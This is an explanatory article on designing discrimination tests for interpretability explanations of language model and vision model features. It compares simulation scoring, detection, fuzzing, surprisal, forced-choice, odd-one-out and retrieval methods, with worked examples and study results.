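# Designing discrimination tests for interpretability explanations

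## Features, explanations and the simulation score

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. One of its main products is the written explanation, a short phrase such as "fires on plural nouns" that states what makes one small part of a network respond. A discrimination test measures how good an explanation is. A judge, either a person or a language model, uses the explanation to distinguish texts that activate the part from texts that do not, or picks the right part or explanation from several. Researchers developed these tests as an alternative to an older measure, the simulation score, but the tests still have some of its weaknesses.

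### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a series of long lists of numbers. A neuron is one position in one of these lists, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. If a neuron's activation is zero on nearly all text but high on a few tokens, whatever those tokens have in common is a fair guess at what the neuron detects.

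A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothesis about the cause, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats polysemantic neurons as the fundamental difficulty in explaining a language model neuron by neuron.

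A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network whose job is to copy the activations of the first while using as few of its own units as possible. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, it takes the list of activations x for one token (512 numbers in the small model Pythia-70M) and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Training adjusts M and b to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term measures the error in reconstructing x, and the second grows with the total activity in c, so a good solution has most of c at zero. Each token is then represented as a sum of a few units from a very large stock. In the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 60 units are active at a time, though a single SAE can have 131,000.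 In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on the activations of GPT-4.

The scoring methods treat neurons and SAE units alike, and "feature" can mean either. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", but not on a list of frozen pizzas and snacks. A language model given the activating passages described the feature as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often with a sense of return or reversal. The description looks sensible but might still be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the feature might ignore forward movement, which would make "directional movement" too broad. Nobody can check millions of features by hand, so the field needed a score that a machine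 could compute.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI in May, introduced the method that later work followed. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, wrote explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 also acted as the judge, which the paper calls the simulator, and tried to predict each neuron's activations from the explanation alone.

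The procedure starts with a large body of text. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 with the highest activations to show the explainer. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features. They cut the text into fragments of 64 tokens, recorded the feature's activation on each token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then gave GPT-4 five of the top 20 fragments, with the number beside each token, and it wrote a sentence describing when the feature fires.

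In the simulation step, the judge gets the explanation and some other fragments without their activations, and predicts an activation for every token. The faster form of the method calculates each prediction from the judge's probabilities instead of having the judge write out a number. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a later rerun with an open model, in which the program reads the probability that the model assigns to each number from 0 to 10 at each blank, then averages the numbers, weighted by those probabilities. If the model assigns 70% to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10, the simulated activation is 2.

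The last step compares the simulated values with the true ones. All the tokens of all the passages go into one pool. Write aᵢ for the true activation on token i, pᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for the two averages. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The simulation score runs from −1 to 1, and a judge whose predictions are unrelated to the actual activations gets about 0. Here is the calculation on six invented tokens, for a feature that responds to "stop" after "won't". The actual and predicted activations both average 2.

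| Token | True a | Predicted p | a − ā | p − p̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| won't | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| calling | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| me | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| today | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 66. The squared deviations add up to 66 for the true values and 80 for the predicted ones, so r = 66 / √(66 × 80) ≈ 0.91.

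The token "stop" supplies 56 of the 66 points. If the judge had predicted 0 there and changed nothing else, r would have dropped to −0.27. A false alarm also lowers the score, and a second 10, on "today", would have cut it to 0.51. Doubling every p or adding 3 to it leaves r unchanged, so a judge can get a perfect score without predicting any activation correctly, as long as its predictions rise and fall in proportion to the true activations.

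### Which passages to score on

A correlation depends heavily on the passages used to compute it. Random passages would give a fair score because they show how the feature behaves in ordinary text, but SAE features activate extremely rarely. According to Paulo and colleagues, each feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a sample of 1,000 random contexts has at least a 90% chance of containing no activations. When the true activations are all zero, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

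Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture, usually called "top-and-random", in which half the text comes from the passages where the feature is most active and half is random. Cunningham and colleagues used five passages of each kind, 640 tokens in total, and accepted a random passage only if the feature's activation varied within it. They wrote that random text is preferable in principle, but that so few tokens would contain strong activations only for the most common features. Paulo and colleagues describe oversampling top passages as a way to reduce variance without much computation, but one that introduces bias.

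The choice of passages affects the score. Cunningham and colleagues rescored their features on random passages alone and found clearly lower scores, as the OpenAI team had before them. Part of that drop is an artefact, because a small random sample tends to miss the rare high activations and underestimate the true correlation. But part may be real, since a judge given both top and random passages can raise its score just by telling the two groups apart, as Chen points out.

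### What the 2023 scores looked like

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations, about one in three hundred, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10, and Chen reports a similar 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations on a sample of 400 neurons from the release. Scores were lower in later layers and when OpenAI tried to explain larger models.

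A score may be low because the explanation is bad, or because the neuron responds to such a mix of things that no short explanation could be good. To investigate the second possibility, the OpenAI team searched for directions (combinations of neurons) that were easier to explain than single neurons. They alternated between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise its score. In layer 10, this raised the average score to 0.718. The result is consistent with superposition, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the increase suggests, because a search that optimizes the score is bound to find high scores.

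SAEs find directions without using the score. Cunningham and colleagues found that their SAE features outscored neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but had almost no advantage in the last layer. Among the first five features in their list, the one described as "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one for legal terms and court case references scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

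OpenAI checked the correlation against a more demanding test, which replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This test took too much compute to run on every neuron. The correlation tracked its results reasonably well, and people tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores. Neither finding rules out a systematic error shared by the correlation and human readers, and OpenAI had already found one such error.

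### The feature that fires on "stop"

The 2023 paper's contribution notes credit Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. A year later, Gao and colleagues described the problem using this neuron, which is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that picks out every instance of "stop" gets a high simulation score even though it is wrong about most of them.

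In July 2024 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, took up the example (with "won't" in place of "can't") and drew a more general lesson from it. They proposed to treat an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts texts into those where the feature is present and those where it is absent. Two numbers then describe how well it does:

- precision: of the texts that the explanation picks out, the share on which the feature really activates;
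- recall: of the texts on which the feature activates, the share that the explanation picks out.

The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, with perfect recall but low precision. "Stop after don't" has perfect precision, but it is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop", which lowers its recall.

Paulo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the EleutherAI post, later gave a statistical reason for the change of view. An SAE feature is almost always zero, so a predictor that gives zero when the feature is off and the feature's average active value when it is on could capture most of the variation in its activations. If so, researchers lose little by asking only whether the feature fires, and not how strongly. This argument depends on sparsity, so it applies less well to neurons, many of which are active to some degree much of the time.

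A hypothetical calculation shows what goes wrong with the simulation score. It uses five top passages and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. Each top passage contains one "stop", on which the feature fires at full strength. The "stop" follows "don't" in three of these passages and "won't" in the other two. The random passages happen to contain no "stop". In the whole corpus, only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", with the same three-to-two split. The calculation also assumes that the judge applies each explanation without error.

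| Explanation | Precision in the corpus | Recall | r on the ten passages | r on the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| any "stop" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The last column approximates r as the square root of precision times recall, which is close for a rare feature that is either on or off. On the ten passages, the broad explanation scores the same as the correct one and much higher than the narrow one. On the whole corpus, it scores much lower than both.

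Random passages are supposed to prevent this, but there are far too few of them. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, five random passages have about a 3% chance of containing one. Even if they do, and the judge wrongly predicts that the feature activates on it, the broad explanation still scores 0.91. Cunningham and colleagues made the problem worse by filtering out random passages in which the feature never activates, including those that contain a plain "stop".

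The problem comes almost entirely from the choice of passages, since the formula sharply lowered the score for the false alarm on "today". Sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) support this. One check measures whether a score falls when an explanation is broadened to cover cases it should not. Across six settings, plain correlation passed at least 99% of the time. Correlation on top-and-random sets passed only 48 to 51% of the time in four of the settings and 93 to 94% in the other two. Recall alone never passed, because adding cases to an explanation cannot lower it.

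Gao and colleagues expected imprecise explanations to become a bigger problem in larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific, because a loose explanation would cover more text where the feature is inactive. Estimating precision properly, with GPT-4 simulating each passage, also required a great deal of computation. They instead used explanations made of word patterns with wildcards, which require much less computation because a program can match them against text without a judge. The 2023 explanations had problems with both precision and recall. In a later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues found that even the best-scoring ones had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

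### The price of simulation

The other reason to move away from simulation was cost. A simulating judge has to read worked examples and then go through each passage token by token. A judge in a discrimination test answers one question per passage, such as whether the feature activates anywhere in it (detection) or whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). EleutherAI measured the difference in July 2024, using five passages per feature. Simulation took about 24,000 input tokens per feature, while detection and fuzzing each took under 800. At the prices then, scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by either of the newer methods. With GPT-4o mini, simulation cost $4,700 and the newer methods $125.

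The simulation prices may be somewhat too high. They are based on 1,598 tokens of output, but another table in the same post lists 74. With the smaller figure, the Claude bill would be nearer $73,000, still almost thirty times the cost of detection. Paulo and colleagues later found that the fast form of simulation needed only about six times as many input tokens as detection for the same 100 passages. But the fast form requires the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide. Using one of those models as judge therefore meant simulating one token at a time, at thirty to forty times the cost of detection.

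In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) still include simulation among the four scores they compare, along with detection and fuzzing. For large numbers of features, though, tests that need less compute are appealing, and the compute saved can be used to test each feature on more passages.

Detection and fuzzing scores take less compute than simulation, but EleutherAI, which developed them, acknowledged that they are still biased towards broad explanations. For example, an explanation might say that a feature fires on every "stop" when it fires only on some. A judge using that explanation will still correctly reject twenty random passages that do not contain the word. The explanation fails only if the tester includes an ordinary "stop" on which the feature does not fire. The result therefore depends on which examples the tester picks, how the tester words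 the question and how the tester counts the answers.

Psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has dealt with problems of this kind since the nineteenth century. Researchers ask people whether they heard a faint tone, for example, or which of two weights was heavier. Their methods for choosing stimuli, and for separating an observer's ability to detect them from a habit of answering yes, also apply to a judge who uses an explanation to sort passages.

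## Yes-or-no questions and forced choices

In a yes-or-no hearing test, the experimenter plays one burst of noise and asks whether it contained a tone. In a forced-choice test, the experimenter plays two bursts, only one of which contains a tone, and asks which burst contained it. Researchers test explanations with both designs, using passages or images instead of noise.

| Format | What the judge sees | Question | Chance level |
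|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | an explanation and a passage | Does the feature activate anywhere in this passage? | 50%, with equal numbers of positives and negatives |
| Fuzzing | an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked | Are the marked tokens the ones that activate the feature? | 50%, with equal numbers of right and wrong markings |
| Surprisal scoring | an explanation followed by a passage | None: the tester measures how well the judge predicts the passage | 50% of positive–negative pairs in the right order |
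| Two-alternative choice | an explanation or some reference examples, then two new examples | Which of the two activates the feature? | 50% |
| Odd-one-out | five examples, usually without an explanation | Which one does not belong? | 20% |

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues use nearly the same prompt for detection and fuzzing. The judge reads the explanation and five passages in random order, then replies with a list of five ones and zeros. The passages are plain text in detection, but in fuzzing some tokens are enclosed in markers, and the judge should answer 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. Neither format is a pure yes-or-no test, because the judge sees all five passages at once and can compare them.

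To compare ways of writing explanations, the team scored each feature on 100 positives and 100 negatives, drawing ten positives from each decile of activation strength. Random explanations had a median score of 0.51 in both fuzzing and detection, about what guessing would give. Explanations written for the feature had medians of 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection.

The medians are close, but a judge needs different knowledge to pass each test. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the", but only in recipes. An explanation that mentions only the word "the" does almost perfectly in fuzzing, because the markers surround "the" in the positives and usually some other word in the negatives. It does badly in detection, because if "the" makes up 5% of tokens, about four in five passages of 32 tokens contain it. The judge therefore accepts all the positives and about four-fifths of the negatives,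 for an accuracy of about 60%.

By contrast, an explanation that mentions only recipes does almost perfectly in detection, because a random negative is hardly ever a recipe. Its fuzzing score depends on where the tester puts the wrong markings. If they are all in passages about other subjects, the judge can reject those passages by topic without looking at the marked words. The explanation fails only if some recipes have the wrong words marked. Paulo and colleagues include such a case among the worked examples in their fuzzing prompt. For a feature about positions in American football, they mark "about" and "men" in a sentence on football coaches and label the marking wrong. A later section covers other ways that the placement of markers can give away answers.

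Real features show the same split. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, had an explanation that was specific about the word that activates it but vague about the context. The explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and it scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. When the markers surrounded "is needed" or "is", the judge recognised a linking verb. Without markers, it rejected the same passages and accepted others on which the feature is inactive, such as one about a neuroscientist who "calls the research" a tour de force.

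Fuzzing can also be too easy at the level of tokens. Another Gemma feature, which the explainer described as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In simulation, the judge had to work out which parts of an address activate the feature, while in fuzzing it only had to tell a marked address from marked ordinary words.

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for 800 explanations. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection, presumably because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection. But the raters' top grade was for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", so the rating scale may have favoured fuzzing.

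One of the worked examples in the detection prompt is also flawed. Its explanation is about football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer marks a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end. None of these players is a tight end, so a judge that imitates the example learns an arbitrary distinction.

### Surprisal scoring

In surprisal scoring the judge makes no decision at all. The tester measures the probability that a language model assigns to a passage x, once after reading the explanation z and once after reading a stock phrase z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the information value of the explanation for that passage:

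v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation should make positives more predictable than it makes negatives. The overall score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive has a higher v than a random negative. If three positives have values of 6, 4 and 1, and three negatives have 2, 0 and −1, the positive has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

This format works with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. An explanation does well if it makes the words of a passage easier to predict. Knowing the topic helps with many words, but knowing that a feature fires on one word helps with only one or two tokens, and chance variation in the rest of the passage can easily hide that effect.

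That may be why surprisal scores agree poorly with the token-level tests. Across the 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal scores had a correlation of 0.62 with detection, 0.34 with human ratings, 0.30 with fuzzing and only 0.15 with simulation. The highest correlation, 0.79, was with embedding scoring, which compares the explanation and the passage as whole texts. The team thinks a better setup could improve the method, but for now a low surprisal score is weak evidence against an explanation that names a specific word.

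### Choosing between two images

Two-alternative choice puts a positive and a negative side by side and has the judge pick the positive. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) brought this method from psychophysics into interpretability in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied feature visualization in Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. In this popular technique, a program alters an image step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The synthetic images are meant to show what the unit detects, so here they take the place of a written explanation.

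Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were synthetic in one condition and ordinary photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range in another.

In the first experiment, ten people averaged 82% correct with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also nearly four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references. In a second experiment, 23 people averaged 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. With only one reference image, people scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. People who knew the technique did no better than the others.

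One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test items are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a unit is to predict how it behaves on natural inputs, which seems right for this purpose. A bigger limitation is that the team chose both test photographs from the extremes of the unit's range to get the best performance possible, so the accuracies are upper limits.

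In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine models, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. For every model, people scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images. With photographs, they scored about 80% on all the models, and no higher on larger models or those trained on more data. The researchers then retested two of the models with slightly less extreme test images, leaving the references unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell nearly to chance. People could recognise what excites a unit most, but could infer little from this about how it responds to other images.

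### Right answers by elimination

Chance in a two-alternative choice is nominally 50%, but people can often beat it without understanding the feature. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) measured this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph and covered a different square in each. One square lowered a unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

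The study tested 323 crowdworkers. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66 to 67% with other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references at all. Two explanation-free rules, which answer without any information about the unit, each scored 63%. One picked the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other picked the copy whose covered area had the least contrast. Accuracy with synthetic images was therefore 17 points above the 50% baseline, but only about seven points above what people could guess from the test images alone and four above what a simple rule could achieve.

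The reference images can also give away the answer. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) describes a trial in which the weakly activating references show monkeys. A participant can answer correctly by rejecting the test image that contains a monkey, without knowing what the unit detects. In Borowski's study, three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

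Colin's team ran into this problem while comparing neurons with dictionary features, which are combinations of neurons, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2026. They found these combinations with non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks activations down into recurring patterns and has the same purpose as an SAE. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 passed the attention checks. Each experiment used 80 neurons and paired each with a dictionary feature that was often dominant in the images that activated the neuron most. In the second and third experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating references that showed the same kinds of things as the strongly activating ones.

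| Experiment | Network | References matched by subject | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features scored higher than neurons each time, and on ResNet50 the lead grew from about five points to nine once the references matched. The elimination shortcut may therefore have hidden part of the difference, though different people took part in each experiment. After inspecting the trials by hand, the researchers also judged that matching the references had only partly solved the problem. ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 on dictionary features, but there was no significant difference between the networks on neurons.

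*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later estimated how far people could get by elimination. The study reran the standard test but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little about what the unit detects. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

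Since the real baseline differs between models, raw accuracies are not comparable. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in Zimmermann's 2023 study, at 83% to 80%, but it is only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own. Subtracting the baseline is a crude correction, because a participant may both recognise the right image and eliminate the wrong one in the same trial. Colin's team later dropped the forced choice and had participants click on the part of a new image where they thought the feature was active, which left no wrong image to eliminate.

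A wrong written explanation also does well in a forced choice, as long as it fits the positives better than the negatives. Suppose a feature fires on the names of vegetables and the explanation is "restaurants". A judge choosing between a soup recipe and a football report picks the recipe because it is closer to restaurants.

### Finding the intruder

In an odd-one-out test, the judge picks the example that differs from the rest. Researchers first used it in 2009 to check topic models, which group words by subject. They asked people to spot a word that did not belong. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to SAE features, using passages instead of words.

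The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each item had five 32-token passages: four that activate a feature, all from the same decile of activation strength, and an intruder that activates other features but not this one. The researchers marked the activating tokens in the first four and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder. A judge who guesses at random picks the intruder 20% of the time.

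The human judges, Paulo and Belrose themselves, averaged 65% across 56 features. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. This is a good result for the features, but the judges had designed the task, and they could remember earlier items from the same feature, while a language model started afresh each time. They shuffled the order of the features to limit the advantage of memory.

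Accuracy was higher for stronger activations. People averaged 78% when the positives came from the highest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the lowest decile than in the highest, though still well above chance. For the features that were easiest overall, it stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, so weak activations of a good feature are not just noise.

The researchers also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature and the intruder differs only in strength. If a feature detects one thing and is either on or off, strong and weak activations should look alike, and the judge should be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 51% of the time when it had to find a passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest. With the roles reversed, it was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This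 is probably because the strongest example is also the most typical, so it looks like it belongs and one of the weaker examples looks out of place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot be both on-or-off and limited to a single meaning.

The features that were easy for people were mostly easy for language models too. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 50 items per feature, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though they were usually lower. The table uses Pearson correlation instead, over the same 56 features.

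| Judge | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time. On a separate set of 40 features, the two humans' results correlated at 0.87, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one human's and 0.69 with the other's. Those figures are rough because each feature had only three to five items.

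The conference version of *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) extended the human sample to 105 features, and the results changed little. Average accuracy was 64%, and the rank correlation with Claude was 0.83. The human scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection. Much of this difference may be because intruder items, like fuzzing items, have marked tokens.

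A judge can find the intruder using any property that the other four examples share, however shallow. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran the test on a model that predicts protein structure. The examples were short stretches of protein with some amino acids marked. In 5,640 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule that compared only which amino acids were marked was right 36.3% of the time. The rule could identify 16 of the 17 features that Claude could identify at least half the time.

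Jedryszek and Crook point out that sharing an amino acid is a real pattern. But a high score based on that pattern is little evidence that a feature tracks anything more interesting, such as a zinc-binding site. They recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the positives. They also found that the test can fail for reasons unrelated to the features. On a set of easy control features, the judge scored 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512.

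### What an explanation adds

The intruder test measures a feature's coherence, meaning how much its activating examples have in common. Paulo and Belrose wanted a measure that would not depend on how well an explainer writes or on whether the pattern has a short description at all. Leaving out the explanation helps with that, but it also means that the score does not measure whether any particular explanation is correct.

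Adding an explanation to the same five examples would not fix this. Suppose the four positives all contain "won't stop" and the explanation is "words for vehicles". A sensible judge notices the repeated phrase, ignores the explanation and finds the intruder. The score is high because the feature is coherent, even though the explanation is wrong. The standard image test has a similar ambiguity, because the reference images are both the explanation and a sample of the feature's behaviour.

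One solution is to run the test with and without the explanation and measure the difference in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, the explanation contributed 15 percentage points. This works poorly for the most coherent features, because judges already score near 100% without the explanation.

Another option is to reverse the proportions, showing one positive and four unrelated negatives and asking which passage fits the explanation. Chance is still 20%. But with only one positive, the passages share no pattern that would reveal the answer, so the judge has to rely on the explanation unless the positive stands out for some accidental reason. This five-way forced choice therefore measures the explanation much more directly than the intruder test does.

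### Which format to use

For written explanations of language model features, detection and fuzzing together are the best starting point. An explanation that scores high on fuzzing but low on detection probably has the right word but the wrong context, while the reverse pattern suggests the right topic but the wrong word. Surprisal scoring is an option when the only available judge is a base model, but it agrees only weakly with the other scores, so it is a poor choice on its own. Odd-one-out is useful earlier, for finding which features are coherent enough to be worth explaining, or for comparing SAEs without an explainer.

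Forced choice is useful with human judges because people differ in how readily they say yes, and a choice between two examples largely removes that difference. It also suits comparisons between kinds of explanation, such as synthetic images and photographs, where every condition uses the same test items. Testers should still measure accuracy without the explanation, because it may be well above 50%. Converting scores between the yes-or-no and forced-choice formats takes some care, as a later section explains.

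The main drawback of forced choice is that it ignores base rates, meaning how often the feature activates in ordinary text. An SAE feature activates on very few passages, but in a forced choice one of the two examples is always a positive, so the judge never has to decide whether a passage activates the feature at all.

A broad and a narrow explanation of the same feature can get the same score when a judge must choose which of two passages is the positive. Suppose the broad one fits every positive but also 20% of negatives, while the narrow one fits 80% of positives and no negatives. The judge follows each explanation exactly, and guesses when it fits both passages or neither. With either explanation, the judge is right in the 80% of pairs where only the positive fits and in half of the rest, for a total of 90%.

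If one passage in 10,000 of ordinary text activates the feature, the broad explanation picks out about 2,000 wrong passages for every right one, while the narrow one picks out no wrong passages. A detection test can reveal this difference if the tester reports the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives is again 90% for both explanations. The test also needs enough negatives. If the narrow explanation had a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99% of the passages it picked out would be wrong, yet a test with 100 random negatives would show no false alarms more than a third of the time.

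## Retrieval tests over a pool of features or explanations

In a retrieval test, the judge ranks a pool of candidates by how well they match a query. The pool may hold five candidates or many thousands, whereas a forced choice between two passages has only one wrong answer to reject. The search can go in three directions.

| Direction | The judge gets | The pool contains | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
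| Explanation to texts | an explanation | passages | Which passages activate the feature? |
| Explanation to feature | an explanation | features | Which feature does the explanation describe? |
| Examples to explanation | examples that activate a feature | explanations | Which explanation belongs to this feature? |

An explanation can help a judge find the passages a feature fires on and still be too general to identify the feature. For example, if a feature fires on plural nouns, a judge given the explanation "plural nouns" can find the right passages but may not pick the right feature, because a model can have dozens of features that fire on plural nouns.

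### Scoring a ranked list

Three common measures use the rank of the right answer. The chance levels below are for a random ranking of n candidates, one of which is right.

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of items on which the right answer comes first. Chance is 1/n.
- Recall at k is the share of items on which the right answer is among the first k. Chance is k/n.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, so an item counts 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. Chance is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n.

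*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports all its rank counts, so the measures are easy to compute. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of two image models, DINOv3 and BiomedParse, using CT and MRI scans. For 100 features from each image model, the medical model MedGemma 27B wrote a description based on five strongly activating images. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same images and ranked five descriptions, the correct one and four from randomly chosen other features.

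| Rank of the right description | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 83 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| BiomedParse | 70 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

For DINOv3, top-1 accuracy is 83%, recall at 2 is 94%, and the MRR is (83 + 11/2 + 3/3 + 3/4)/100 ≈ 0.90. The figures for BiomedParse are 70%, 87% and 0.82. A judge ranking at random would get 20%, 40% and 0.46.

These scores are probably higher than typical features would get, because the team tested the 100 features that responded most consistently to particular organs. The judge also saw the same images the explainer had used, so a description that fitted only those five images could still rank first.

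When a query has several right answers, recall at k is the share of them that appear in the first k results. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses queries with one right answer and queries with several. "What does dimension 47 encode?" has one, while "Which dimensions relate to smiling?" counts as correct every dimension that has smiling among its strongest associations. If 101 features fit a query, recall at 10 cannot exceed 10/101, or about 10%.

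### From an explanation to texts

Embedding scoring, another of the methods that Paulo and colleagues introduced, treats the explanation as a search query and the passages as documents. It relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The tester embeds the explanation, with an instruction to retrieve related sentences, and then embeds a mixture of positives and random negatives. The similarity between explanation q and passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

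cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is the AUC, as in surprisal scoring, but the passages are ranked by similarity. The median AUC was about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for random explanations.

The main advantage is the low cost. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $50, compared with $588 for detection with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The embedding model had only 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

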